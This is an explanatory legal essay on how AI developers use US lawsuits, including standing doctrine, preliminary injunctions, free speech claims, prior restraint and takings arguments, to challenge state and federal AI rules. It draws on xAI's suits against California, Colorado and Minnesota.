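# How AI developers can use lawsuits and legal claims to resist government control

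## How a company can stop a government in court

A company that objects to a law or an official decision can ask a judge to declare it invalid, bar officials from enforcing it, or make the government pay for the damage. Tobacco, oil and telecoms companies have done this for decades, and AI developers, the companies that train and offer AI models, have begun to do the same. Within a year, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over a California law on disclosing training data (*xAI v. Bonta*), a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (*xAI v. Weiser*) and a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people (*X.AI v. Ellison*).

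These lawsuits target state control, meaning any binding act by which a government taxes, licenses, inspects, restricts, directs or takes over a developer's work. Lobbying can defeat the same measures if it wins enough votes, but a company that sues needs a legal right that the government has infringed. The size of the majority behind a law therefore hardly matters in court. Minnesota's legislators passed a ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), and a federal appeals court suspended it five months later.

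In most lawsuits over AI, the developer is the defendant. Users and bereaved families sue over injuries, and *AI meets the gavel*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that wrongful death claims remain the main basis of product liability suits against generative AI companies. Copyright owners also sue, and *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a University of Florida survey, divides their cases into those about the works used to train a model and those about what the model produces. Governments sue too. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe. In all these cases the developer defends its conduct under rules that already bind it, whereas a developer that sues to resist government control challenges the rule.

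Developers' challenges to government AI rules are a small part of AI litigation. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's public archive of federal court opinions up to 25 April 2026 and kept 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool of litigation, typically because someone had used it to write court papers. Among the other 342, companies were defendants in 265 and government bodies in 24. Eight of those 24 concerned intellectual property, including Stephen Thaler's attempts to have the US patent office recognise an AI system as an inventor. People also sue governments over how officials use AI, so probably well under 16 of the opinions involved a developer challenging an AI rule. Yu and Hutson found no litigation over the certification of AI systems as safe.

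The count covers only written federal opinions, so it leaves out state courts and any suit that ended before a judge wrote an opinion. Its two search terms also miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm", and it ends three months before xAI sued Minnesota. The number of opinions is also a poor measure of the effect of lawsuits, since a single order can suspend a law for a whole industry.

### Five kinds of control

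Which claim a company brings depends mostly on what the government wants from it. The pairings below are the usual ones in American courts.

| Kind of control | Example | Usual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Publishing a summary of training data | Compelled speech (the government forces the company to say something); loss of trade secrets (information that has value because its owner keeps it secret) |
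| Limits on models or uses | Banning software that undresses people in photographs | Free speech; against a state law, also preemption (federal law displaces it) and the dormant Commerce Clause (states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade, even where Congress is silent) |
| Licences and pauses | Government approval before a model's release | Lack of authority: the agency has gone beyond the powers Congress gave it |
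| Taxes | A levy on digital services | Discrimination against interstate or online business |
| Compelled service or seizure | An order to supply a model to the military | A taking (seizure of private property, or regulation so severe that it counts as one) without the compensation the Constitution requires; lack of authority |

Companies often bring several claims at once, because a judge who rejects one may accept another. The claims also differ in how the government can respond if it loses. Congress can pass a statute granting an agency the authority a court said it lacked, but a legislature whose law violates the right to free speech has to write a different law.

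### Who may sue, whom and when

To sue in federal court, a company must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. A company that has not yet been fined can have standing under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, an anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard attacking an Ohio congressman, but the billboard's owner refused because Ohio law prohibited false statements in campaigns. The Court let the group sue. A plaintiff has standing before enforcement if it intends to do something in which it arguably has a constitutional interest, a statute forbids it, and there is a credible threat of prosecution.

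A developer whose product is clearly covered by a new law will often, but not automatically, pass this test. Minnesota asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit for lack of standing, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI maintained that its image generator had "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures of real people, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), yet to have standing it had to show that the ban reached something it meant to go on doing. In its complaint, xAI dealt with this by stressing the law's breadth. According to Fortune (2026), it objected that the ban covered images whose subjects had consented, defined intimate parts broadly enough to include body parts people routinely show in public, and gave no safe harbour to companies that try in good faith to prevent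 abuse.

A company challenging an American state's law usually sues the official who would enforce it, because states have immunity from most suits in federal court. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), challengers have been able to ask a federal judge to forbid such an official to enforce an unconstitutional law. This is why the case names include Bonta, Weiser and Ellison, the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Minnesota. To challenge a federal rule, a company generally sues the agency and its head.

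Companies prefer to bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit filed before the government has applied the law to them, because the alternative is to break the law and risk the penalties. Minnesota's ban carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, so a thousand offending images, which an image generator can produce very quickly, could cost a company $500 million. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that people need not expose themselves to arrest before challenging a statute that deters them from exercising their rights.

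### The preliminary injunction

A lawsuit can last for years, so a company's main early goal is a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law or act while the case is pending. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

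In *Winter*, environmental groups sued the US Navy over sonar exercises that they believed injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts thought that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only that irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court called that too lenient and required plaintiffs to show that such harm was likely. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have kept a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case makes up for a weaker showing of harm. The Court ruled for the Navy on the remaining factors, without deciding whether the groups were right about the law, because it found that the need to train sailors against enemy submarines plainly outweighed the groups' interests. A government that can credibly tie an AI rule to national defence would begin with a similar advantage.

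A developer with a respectable but untested argument might win, and that possibility is enough for its lawsuit to continue. To get an injunction suspending the law in the meantime, it must persuade the judge that the argument will probably succeed. The judge is only predicting the outcome, often from written filings and before any trial, so a company can obtain the injunction and still lose the case.

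Irreparable harm means harm that money cannot later put right. According to the law firm Hunton, there is no need for an injunction if damages would fully compensate the plaintiff. Developers like free speech claims partly because, since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), courts have generally treated even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

Waiting to sue can undermine a company's claim of irreparable harm. xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, nearly three months after the ban became law and five days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order (an emergency order that lasts until the court can hear both sides properly) and, on 4 September, a preliminary injunction. Frank wrote that the late filing "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", in a passage quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He also found that the public interest lay "steeply"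 with the state, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. A request to suspend the law during the appeal failed too, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. Then on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The injunction is temporary, and the order does not show which of the four factors changed the outcome or decide whether the ban violates free speech.

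The same appeals court had been stricter in February, when it ruled on a challenge by Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, to a 2023 state law against AI-generated videos meant to influence elections. The judges agreed that Franson had standing but held that waiting 16 months to ask for an injunction was too long, Mealey's reported in *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). A fight over temporary relief can also easily take as long as the trial itself. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judges noted that the trial court had ruled on preliminary relief in January 2025 and that the case could probably have moved towards a final judgment in the following year. The plaintiffs had instead appealed and agreed to put the rest of the case on hold.

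### How much of the law, and how strict a test

A company must also choose how broadly to challenge a law. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in all or most of its uses. In an as-applied challenge, it argues only that the government may not use the law in a particular way against that company or product. A successful facial challenge can invalidate the entire law, and this approach works well for lawsuits filed before there are any facts about enforcement.

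A facial challenge is also much harder to win. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. In a facial challenge on free speech grounds, the challenger has to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In other fields the burden is normally even heavier. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on *Moody* against xAI, reminding the judge that choosing a facial challenge "comes at a cost" and arguing that xAI had in effect conceded that the ban had many lawful applications. xAI could hardly have avoided conceding some, since the ban also covers sexual images of children.

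A company can challenge a law as a whole and still ask a court to block enforcement only against itself. In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Minnesota described xAI's challenge as facial, but xAI asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to bar enforcement only "against xAI", according to the court's order.

American courts use three levels of review to decide how good a reason the government needs for a law. Under strict review, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more than necessary. Under intermediate review, the law needs only an important interest and a reasonably close fit with its aim. Under rational-basis review, the law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the challenger carries the burden of proof and usually loses. Laws that single out speech for its content generally face strict review, many rules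 on advertising or on the time and manner of speech face intermediate review, and ordinary business regulation faces rational-basis review. Much of the argument in AI cases is therefore about whether a rule regulates speech or a product.

A ruling at this stage can decide whether a law applies while the case goes on. In a case over a Texas law that requires app stores to verify users' ages, a trial judge applied strict review and blocked the law. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which found that Texas had made a strong showing that it would succeed. The appeals court lifted the block on 4 June 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026), so the law applied during the case.

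### What a court can order

The mildest remedy is a declaration, a formal ruling that a law or act is invalid. It doesn't order anyone to do anything, but officials normally comply with it. In *Winter*, the court mentioned a declaration as one alternative to an injunction that would have dire consequences. A permanent injunction goes further by forbidding enforcement for good, and officials who violate it can be held in contempt of court.

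The Texas trial judge had issued "universal" injunctions, which protect everyone and not just the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court curbed these in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), holding that federal courts probably lack the power to give more relief than the plaintiffs need. So it now matters more who is a party to the suit. The Court left open a separate remedy against federal agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, a court can set aside an unlawful rule, and courts have long understood this to cancel the rule for everyone.

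Damages are less useful because governments are immune from most claims for money. The main exceptions are claims over takings of private property, for which the Constitution itself requires compensation, and claims under investment treaties, which let foreign investors seek damages before a private tribunal.

### Who brings the cases

A developer that sues alone, as xAI has done, controls its own arguments and can offer evidence about its own product. It also bears all the cost and publicity, and in Minnesota the publicity was for opposing a law against fake nudes. A trade association spreads the cost and publicity among its members. An association such as NetChoice, which represents internet companies and was the plaintiff in *Moody*, can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued in its own name.

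The newest plaintiff is the federal government. In January 2026 a Justice Department memo set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. The department can sue a state itself or join a company's suit as a party, as it did in *xAI v. Weiser* in April. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought this might encourage more companies to sue. xAI filed its Minnesota case three months later, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department had filed in support of the company by 20 August.

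## Whether AI models and their outputs are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If a developer can bring a business regulation under it, the case may move from rational-basis review, which the government nearly always passes, to strict review, which it usually fails. The developer's argument runs like this:

1. A model's code, or the text and images it produces, is expression.
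2. The developer, or the user who reads the output, has a constitutional right to that expression.
3. The rule restricts the expression because of its content.
4. Strict review therefore applies, and the government cannot justify the rule under it.

Courts have settled little of this for generative AI. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had given no definitive guidance even on whether a chatbot's output is speech. A company can get past the first two steps and still lose, as TikTok did in the Supreme Court in January 2025.

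### Code and weights

The idea that software is speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it or post it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas, so the licensing scheme restrained speech. The majority limited its ruling to source code, and the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent.

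*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

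That qualification decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the program was speech. But the copyright statute restricted the program because it could unlock discs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it. The court therefore applied intermediate review and upheld an order to take the program down.

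A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court had given software even less protection. The defendants sold a program that issued buy and sell signals for currency futures, and advised customers to follow every signal without second-guessing it. The court regarded such signals as commands that bypassed the customer's judgement, and held that the government could require the sellers to register. An AI agent that places orders or moves money is much more like this program than a chatbot answering a history question is.

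How these cases apply to an AI model depends on which part of the model a rule covers. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the US could constitutionally license AI models. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They don't think it protects the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because nobody discusses the trillions of weights individually and their function is to instruct a machine. If they are right, developers would have a much weaker First Amendment challenge to rules on releasing models, since such rules mostly govern the weights.

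A developer's best reply is probably *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The majority reasoned that creating and spreading information is speech. A developer could argue that this covers model weights, since prescription records are also data rather than prose. The government could answer that salespeople read those records and used them to persuade doctors, and that Vermont had singled out marketers because it disliked their message. A limit on releasing weights need not single out anyone for their message. Academics who publish weights for others to study would have a better claim than a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access.

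Winning on this point might not help developers much, because courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny under *Corley*. Mark and Scher list later cases over software for simulating nuclear reactors and files for 3D-printed guns. The judges disagreed on whether the software was speech, but they sided with the government because of what the software could do.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's output?

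Developers have a stronger case when a rule concerns what a model writes. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though the player helps determine what happens on screen. On this view, protected expression must communicate something, but a human doesn't have to compose it at the moment it appears.

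TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, disagrees. It argues that a language model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that the First Amendment should exclude such text just as copyright law denies protection to works no human created. The video game comparison is imperfect, since human writers script most of what game characters say. The copyright comparison is imperfect too, because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also limits what a government may suppress. If the First Amendment did not cover AI text at all, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the free speech advocate Becca Branum similarly worried that a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

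Someone probably has a speech right at stake, but the chatbot has the weakest claim to it. The developer can claim the right under *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case on Florida's and Texas's social media laws. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, applies this reasoning to AI. It compares the choices a developer makes in selecting training data, setting the goals of alignment training and designing guardrails to those of a newspaper editor.

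*Moody* leaves room for doubt, however. The majority did not address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) infers that chatbots may get weaker protection, since they mainly respond to users' prompts. That inference goes beyond the passage, because a chatbot trained to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular way also applies its developer's standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion is more troubling for developers. She asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts qualify.

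*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026), a philosopher's survey of the debate, raises another difficulty under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), which treats conduct as expressive if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise. A guardrail that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual may convey no particular message to the user, and chatbots constantly produce statements their developers would disagree with. Developers can respond with *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected a parade's organisers although the parade had no single clear message. *Hurley* helps developers defend a chatbot's general character and policies, but is less useful for defending an individual answer they neither foresaw nor wanted.

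Claiming a model's output as its own speech can also expose a developer to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. As a result, TikTok could not use the federal statute that shields websites from liability for other people's posts. Similarly, a developer that calls a chatbot's answers its own speech makes it easier for someone the chatbot has defamed to sue the developer.

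A developer can avoid this problem by relying on its users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office withheld foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the American addressee's right to receive the material, so the foreign publisher's rights did not matter. Barthold considers users' rights the strongest basis for protecting AI output and also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), where the Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Otherwise, booksellers would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer facing penalties for every bad answer might likewise make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions.

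The difficulty is that a person wrote the magazine and the books, but not the chatbot's output. Mark and Scher point out that the sound of a falling tree isn't speech just because someone hears it. They avoid this problem by treating the chatbot as a tool for the user's expression, like a paintbrush. This suits a user who asks for a campaign leaflet better than one who asks for medical advice. Brown cites the philosopher Fisher, who doubts that it works even for the leaflet, because so much of the detailed wording comes from the model.

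Still, listeners' rights are the developer's best argument. Courts protect readers mainly because officials should not decide which ideas people encounter, and their reasons apply to a machine's answer about abortion or taxes as much as to a pamphlet. Brown notes that some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion and would let governments require balanced answers to keep citizens well informed. American courts have allowed such a duty for broadcasters, but in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court refused to let Florida force newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticised.

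### *Garcia* and the cases since

The first prominent test was a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Her claims against the company, Character Technologies, included negligence and selling a defective product. The company asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, the company compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media.

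On 21 May 2025, Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as quoted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas expressed in it.

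Free speech groups objected. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) asked for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also filed a brief, arguing that the output reflects the choices of developers and users but accepting that governments can regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm. Conway declined to send the question to the appeals court. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal, reports that the case settled in January 2026. The settlement meant that no higher court reviewed Conway's order.

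*Garcia* is therefore weak authority for the view that AI output is not speech. Conway was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and she could have changed her mind after seeing evidence. Her distinction between the app's design and its content may be more useful to governments, because a state could require age checks or a button for reporting abuse without regulating any particular answer. Eric Goldman's blog calls the distinction illusory because it is hard to describe a defect in such an app without discussing what the app says. It also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly on First Amendment grounds.

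Judges have continued to disagree about design rules. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that banned social media companies from using designs, algorithms or features they knew could be harmful. The judge thought the law prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The Florida half of *Moody* is also unfinished. In June 2026 the trial judge again treated content moderation as protected and called the state's law "literally impossible" to obey. But he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026).

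The next ruling on chatbots may come from another Florida case, in which a victim's widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The man accused of the shooting allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, and the widow has asked the federal court to reject that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The appeals court that suspended Minnesota's nudification ban in *X.AI v. Ellison* gave no reasons, so its order does not settle whether AI models and their outputs are protected speech.

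### How a speech claim can succeed and still lose

If a court accepts that a rule affects protected speech, the level of review depends mainly on whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Content-based laws face strict review under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court explained that a rule is not automatically content-based just because officials must read the speech to apply it. The city treated signs advertising something located elsewhere differently from signs about the premises they stood on. An inspector had to read a sign to classify it, but the city had no interest in its message.

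A content-neutral law has to pass only intermediate scrutiny. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* says a judge would ask whether an AI rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, avoids burdening much more speech than necessary, and leaves people other adequate ways to communicate. The answers depend heavily on the facts, so a carefully written rule has a fair chance of surviving review.

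*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that a law can greatly affect speech and still survive a First Amendment challenge if the court finds it content-neutral. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the US, where about 170 million people used it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found the law content-neutral because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, and unanimously upheld it under intermediate review. The government had also argued that China might manipulate what users saw, which is a concern about content, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone.

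The ruling gives the US government a fairly clear route to restricting models controlled by foreign adversaries. It helps less against American developers, since the justices stressed how narrow their decision was and relied on the threat from China. But it shows that a government improves its chances in court if it records a serious reason, unrelated to the content of a model's outputs, for its rule.

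*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) went further, because the Texas law plainly depended on content. It required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court had applied strict review to a federal law meant to keep online pornography from children. In *Paxton*, six justices applied intermediate review and upheld the Texas law. They reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, that a state may check ages to enforce that limit, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. Justice Kagan, joined by two others in dissent, would have applied strict review.

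The reasoning in *Paxton* should apply to AI models only when they produce sexual material unsuitable for children. Minors have a right to most other speech, including the violent games in *Entertainment Merchants*. But lower courts have already let states restrict minors' access to much more than pornography. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit allowed Texas to enforce its age checks for app stores, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. *netchoice*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Gellis on the blog Techdirt, treats the Ohio ruling as a sign that approval of age checks is spreading beyond pornography. Laws on AI companions for children are an obvious candidate for similar approval.

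### When a licence is a prior restraint

American courts treat licensing separately because it stops speech before anyone has heard it. A prior restraint is an order or rule that forbids expression in advance or requires official permission for it. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, since a censor can suppress material without having to prove that it did harm.

Mark and Scher distinguish outright bans on publication from permit systems. The ban they consider is a scheme to classify AI research, modelled on the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. Such a scheme would probably fail unless the government could show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, the test Justice Potter Stewart proposed in the Pentagon Papers case (1971). The one example that helps the government is *United States v. Progressive*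 (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case ended without an appeals court ruling after a newspaper published similar information. The government could describe a bomb's effects precisely, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher thought it had no comparable demonstration for AI.

A permit system can survive if it limits the discretion of the officials who run it. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards that a licensing law for models should include:

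- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Courts may not insist on the last requirement. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have dropped it because an applicant whose whole business depends on a licence has a strong incentive to go to court. A frontier developer certainly has that incentive too. A content-neutral permit system, such as one for large events in a park, does not need the full *Freedman* procedure under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), though it still needs adequate standards.

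Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow licensing even if models or their outputs are speech. They see safety tests for scheming, power-seeking or dangerous capabilities as tests of conduct, unlike the Chinese censorship that makes DeepSeek R1 avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. They admit that conduct and speech are hard to separate, because a language model acts by producing text, and training it to avoid one kind of output can change others. They also accept that tests for help with biological weapons would probably be content-based and face strict review. They advise legislators to assume a high level of speech protection when writing the law.

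Their conclusion seems right for a licence that depends on security, testing procedures and measured capabilities. It is too optimistic for one that gives an agency broad power to decide whether a model is "safe" or "aligned", because an official could use those words to refuse a model whose politics he dislikes. Although the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, it is still a useful warning. The majority objected to officials' wide discretion, the lack of firm deadlines and the absence of meaningful court review, and a hastily drafted AI law could easily have the same faults. Prompt decisions can also conflict with thorough testing. In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court pointed approvingly to a procedure in which a judge ruled within days, and testing a frontier model thoroughly can take much longer. A law could reduce this conflict by letting developers submit models for testing during training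 and setting a fixed deadline for the final decision.

### Four rules under the same test

The table applies the developer's argument to four possible rules. Each prediction is for a clearly written version of the rule, applied to an American company.

| Rule | Does it depend on content? | Likely review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | No | Intermediate at most | Government wins |
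| Ban on bioweapon instructions | Yes | Strict | Uncertain; a narrow ban could survive |
| Duty to avoid discriminatory output | Depends on the output | Rational-basis for hiring or lending decisions, strict for conversation | Government wins on decisions and probably loses on conversation |
| Ban on political persuasion | Yes | Strict | Developer wins |

A cap on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, applies regardless of what the model will later output. Developers might compare it to the tax on ink and paper that the Supreme Court struck down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which in practice fell on a few large newspapers. The comparison is imperfect because companies use large computers for much besides language models, whereas newspapers use ink only to print. The government could also cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which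 the Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place and did not treat the closure as a speech restriction. The cap would be much more vulnerable if it covered only chatbots and the legislature had justified it by their influence on public opinion.

The government clearly has a compelling interest in restricting bioweapon instructions, so the dispute would be over how precisely a ban serves that interest. Much of the relevant biology is in textbooks. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing risk thresholds from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies to show that a rule targets the most dangerous material. They also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. *Holder* offers only limited support, because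 it concerned help given directly to known terrorists, while a chatbot answers anyone. Existing federal law on teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction applies only if the teacher intends or knows that someone will use the lesson for a violent crime. A ban that punished developers for every forbidden answer, however hard they had tried to prevent it, would also be vulnerable under *Smith*. One that required reasonable safeguards against detailed, usable instructions would be much more likely to survive.

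A duty to avoid discrimination can apply to a model's decisions or to the text it generates. If a model scores job applicants, the law regulates the hiring decision, and in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". If the same duty applied to essays, jokes or answers about immigration, the state would be telling a developer which views its chatbot may express. The developer could then cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Legislators who want to regulate automated decisions, as Colorado did in the law at issue in *xAI v. Weiser*, therefore have good reason to limit the duty explicitly to those decisions and exclude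 general conversation.

A ban on political persuasion by chatbots would restrict the speech that American courts protect most strongly. It would stop voters from asking a chatbot for the best case for a candidate, and campaign volunteers from using one to write a leaflet. Fear of misinformation would not justify the ban, because the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to treat false statements as a category of unprotected speech. Narrower rules are possible. A state could probably punish people who use a chatbot to trick others about when or where to vote. Congress already bars most foreigners from spending money to influence American elections, and the Court upheld that restriction in *Bluman v. FEC* (2012).

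## When limits on AI count as taking property

Even if a cap on training compute survives a free speech challenge, a developer can ask the government to compensate it for its losses. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation", and the same rule binds the states. A company making a takings claim usually accepts that the government may act, and argues only that taxpayers should share a cost that would otherwise fall on a few owners.

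### Three kinds of taking

A physical taking occurs when the government seizes property, occupies it or gives other people access to it. The government must then pay, even if the loss is small and its reasons are good. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a family of California raisin growers refused to hand over part of their crop under a federal programme that kept prices up by holding raisins off the market. The government demanded 47% of the crop in one year and promised only a share of any profit left after it disposed of the raisins. The Supreme Court ruled for the growers and held that the Constitution protects movable goods from seizure just as it protects land. It also said that a limit on production could cost growers as much without being a physical taking. By that logic, a law that made developers give public researchers a tenth of their computing time for free would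 look like a physical taking, while a cap on training would not.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule to temporary access. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and six justices held that the state had taken the farmers' right to keep people out. A developer could cite the case against a law that stationed outside evaluators in its offices. However, the majority said that most health and safety inspections would not be takings, and that a government may make inspection a condition of a licence if the inspection relates to the risks of the licensed activity. A legislature that wants inspectors inside AI companies therefore has a reason to make their visits a licence condition.

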